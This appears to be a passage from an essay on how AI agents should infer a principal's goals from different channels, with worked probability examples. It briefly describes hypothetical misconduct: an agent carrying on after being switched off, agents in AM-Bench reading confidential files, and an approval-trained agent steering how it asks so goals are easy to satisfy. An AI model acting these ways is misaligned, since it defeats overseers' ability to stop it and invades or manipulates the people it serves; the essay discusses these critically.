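Badly designed questions can confuse people. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) gives the example of a robot that is unsure how high to carry dishes and how to stack them. The robot shows one movement with the wrong height and the right stacking, and another with the reverse. The researchers expected people to avoid the mistake that mattered more to them, but some participants weren't sure which part of such questions to focus on. The researchers now think a robot should ask about one preference at a time to learn what people want, although it can vary several when it is only showing what it has learned. Even clear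 questions may narrow people's thinking, since students given four examples overlooked more objectives than students given a blank page.

A gentler version is to propose a channel and let the principal decide. In the image experiment, people readily took advice to hand over more images, but doing so barely improved their accuracy. People may therefore accept a proposal that barely helps them.

### Testing channels on held-out judgements

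A designer can test the channels instead of relying on anyone's opinion of them. The consultant conveys the same goal in an email and by answering questions, then judges a set of itineraries that the agent has set aside. The agent predicts those judgements once from the email and once from the answers, then uses the channel that led to better predictions. This resembles using seed questions to test experts.

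The test requires the least self-knowledge of the four designs, because people only have to recognise a good result. But it needs a lot of data. Suppose the answers correctly predict 16 of 20 judgements and the email predicts 13, with five that only the answers get right and two that only the email gets right. If the two were equally good predictors, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. With 200 judgements in the same proportions, it would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

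Few people would judge 200 itineraries to improve their emails. Pooling data across people would help, but it would show which channel works best on average rather than which one suits the consultant. The PRISM participants' histories were too short to show what each person consistently rewarded, so individual tests probably make sense only for tasks a person does very often.

The inconsistency that people showed in the kidney experiment makes the test harder. Suppose the consultant's judgements match what they really want 85% of the time, and the mistakes are random. A channel that is right 90% of the time would then appear right 78% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time would appear right 64% of the time, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 14.

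More judgements can make up for random mistakes, but not for a bias that the test shares with one of the channels. If someone chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot, their comparisons would look accurate in a test that uses choices, and their prices would look accurate in a test that uses prices. If the consultant judges the held-out itineraries by picking between pairs, comparisons have an unfair advantage. Ratings after real trips would be fairer, but they take months to collect.

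If every itinerary gets the consultant home in time, the itineraries still won't reveal the birthday, so the designer should include some that are bad in unusual ways. Even then, the results alone won't show that an agent read confidential files along the way, as some agents did in AM-Bench.

### Authority and influence

If someone sends an email and an agent responds with ten questions because emails usually work badly, the agent overrules a decision that the person was entitled to make. This is a serious objection to letting systems choose channels. According to a Model Spec passage that Mowshowitz quotes on a similar problem, a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides" what someone wants undermines their agency. The model can point out consequences they may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction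 of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

The same approach could work for choosing a channel. The agent can tell the consultant that the last three emails led to changes later, suggest picking from three itineraries instead, and work from the email if the consultant says no. The consultant may end up with a worse trip, but people are normally free to make that mistake with their own trips. The case for leaving the choice to the user is weaker when others would bear the consequences. Jeon and colleagues note that a system that adapts to its users takes some control away from its designers, which may be fine for a home robot but not for a self-driving car.

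An agent can doubt that a principal's choice of channel is informative and still leave that choice to the principal. It can follow the consultant's rules to the letter without inferring, from the consultant's use of rules, that money matters most. Dropping the meta-choice assumption therefore takes no authority away from the principal.

An agent that considers people poor at choosing channels might conclude, after being switched off, that they should have corrected it instead, and carry on. Whether it stops must therefore not depend on what it learns from being switched off. According to 日本時事新聞, the Model Spec has a Root principle that a model cooperates with authorised people who want to pause, correct or shut it down, and the model has to regard its own judgement as fallible even when it is confident.

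A second objection is that whoever picks the channel can influence the answer. A seller can favor the long shot by asking people for prices, or the safe bet by asking them to choose. In the die-rolling experiment, people were much more likely to ask for cheating when they used a dial than when they used rules. An agent trained to earn approval might learn to ask in whatever way produces goals that are easy to satisfy, even if nobody intended it to.

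This is a good reason to be careful, but it applies to the other designs too. Making instructions the default also influences what people ask for, and so does a person's habit of writing emails. There may be no neutral channel for preferences that people form while answering. A designer can still select channels by how well they predict later judgements, rather than by how pleased people are with the agent, and can ask about important matters in more than one way. The designer should also make the choice of channel visible so that people can object to it.

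People are so bad at judging what they have conveyed that it is also fair to question whether systems can judge what they have understood. Systems can be very well calibrated where there are correct answers to learn from, as the AI system in the image experiment was. But goals provide no such answers, and coding models have repeatedly settled on the same wrong reading of a task. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand.

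A designer can measure a system's errors on held-out judgements more easily than a person can discover their own errors. The system can make thousands of predictions, and the designer can compare them with what people said. This comparison doesn't establish that the system understands a new kind of task, so it would still need to show its interpretation before doing anything that is hard to undo.

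### Combining channels

Each of these designs can use more than one channel. In the model by Jeon and colleagues, an agent can combine evidence by multiplying the probabilities of each thing the principal did, with a separate reliability for each channel. They illustrate this with a robot arm that must move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table.

1. The designer writes a reward function that works in two training layouts. Many of the 1,371 candidate goals fit it equally well, and some of them would bring the arm too close to the person or the table in other layouts.
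2. The robot shows a movement that stays too close to the table, and the designer improves it. This rules out goals that give up too much efficiency to stay near the table.
3. The designer picks the better of two further movements. Every goal that remains now produces the right behaviour in all four layouts.

The researchers knew the true goal and gave answers that fitted it, so the example shows what channels can add to each other when all are accurate. Studies with real people often fix the mix of channels in advance. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), for instance, people in the combined-method group gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. With a fixed mix, people don't have to know which channel suits them, but it takes more of their time.

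Multiplying the evidence can hide a conflict. If the consultant's email favours goal 1 by four to one and their comparisons favour goal 2 by four to one, the agent ends up at 50%, as it would if the consultant had told it nothing. The agent should treat these situations differently. When the evidence conflicts, the consultant has probably left something out, misunderstood a question or changed their mind, so another question is likely to be worth the interruption.

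A simple calculation shows how useful this warning could be. Suppose the agent must choose between two options, and the email and the comparisons each indicate the right one 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree in 68% of cases, and are right in 94% of those. When they disagree, in the other 32%, each is right half the time. If the agent asks the consultant only when they disagree, and the consultant's answer is always right, the agent chooses correctly 96% of the time.

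Agreement is less reassuring if both channels can fail for the same reason. Suppose that in one case in ten the consultant has forgotten something, such as the birthday, that makes both channels wrong. The channels are then right in only 81% of the cases where they agree, so agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than disagreement is that something is wrong.

Some disagreement is noise. If the consultant contradicts themselves in 15% of repeated comparisons, an email that conflicts with 15% of their comparisons is not a concern. The agent needs to repeat some questions to learn what level of conflict is normal for that person.

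When the conflict is larger, the agent shouldn't decide by itself which channel to believe because, as with the two bets, the contradiction doesn't show which answer to give up. The agent can put the two statements side by side and ask. People often let false records of their own choices stand, so the agent would learn less from asking the consultant to confirm a summary than from asking, "You asked for a cheap flight but picked the expensive one twice. Which matters more on this trip?"
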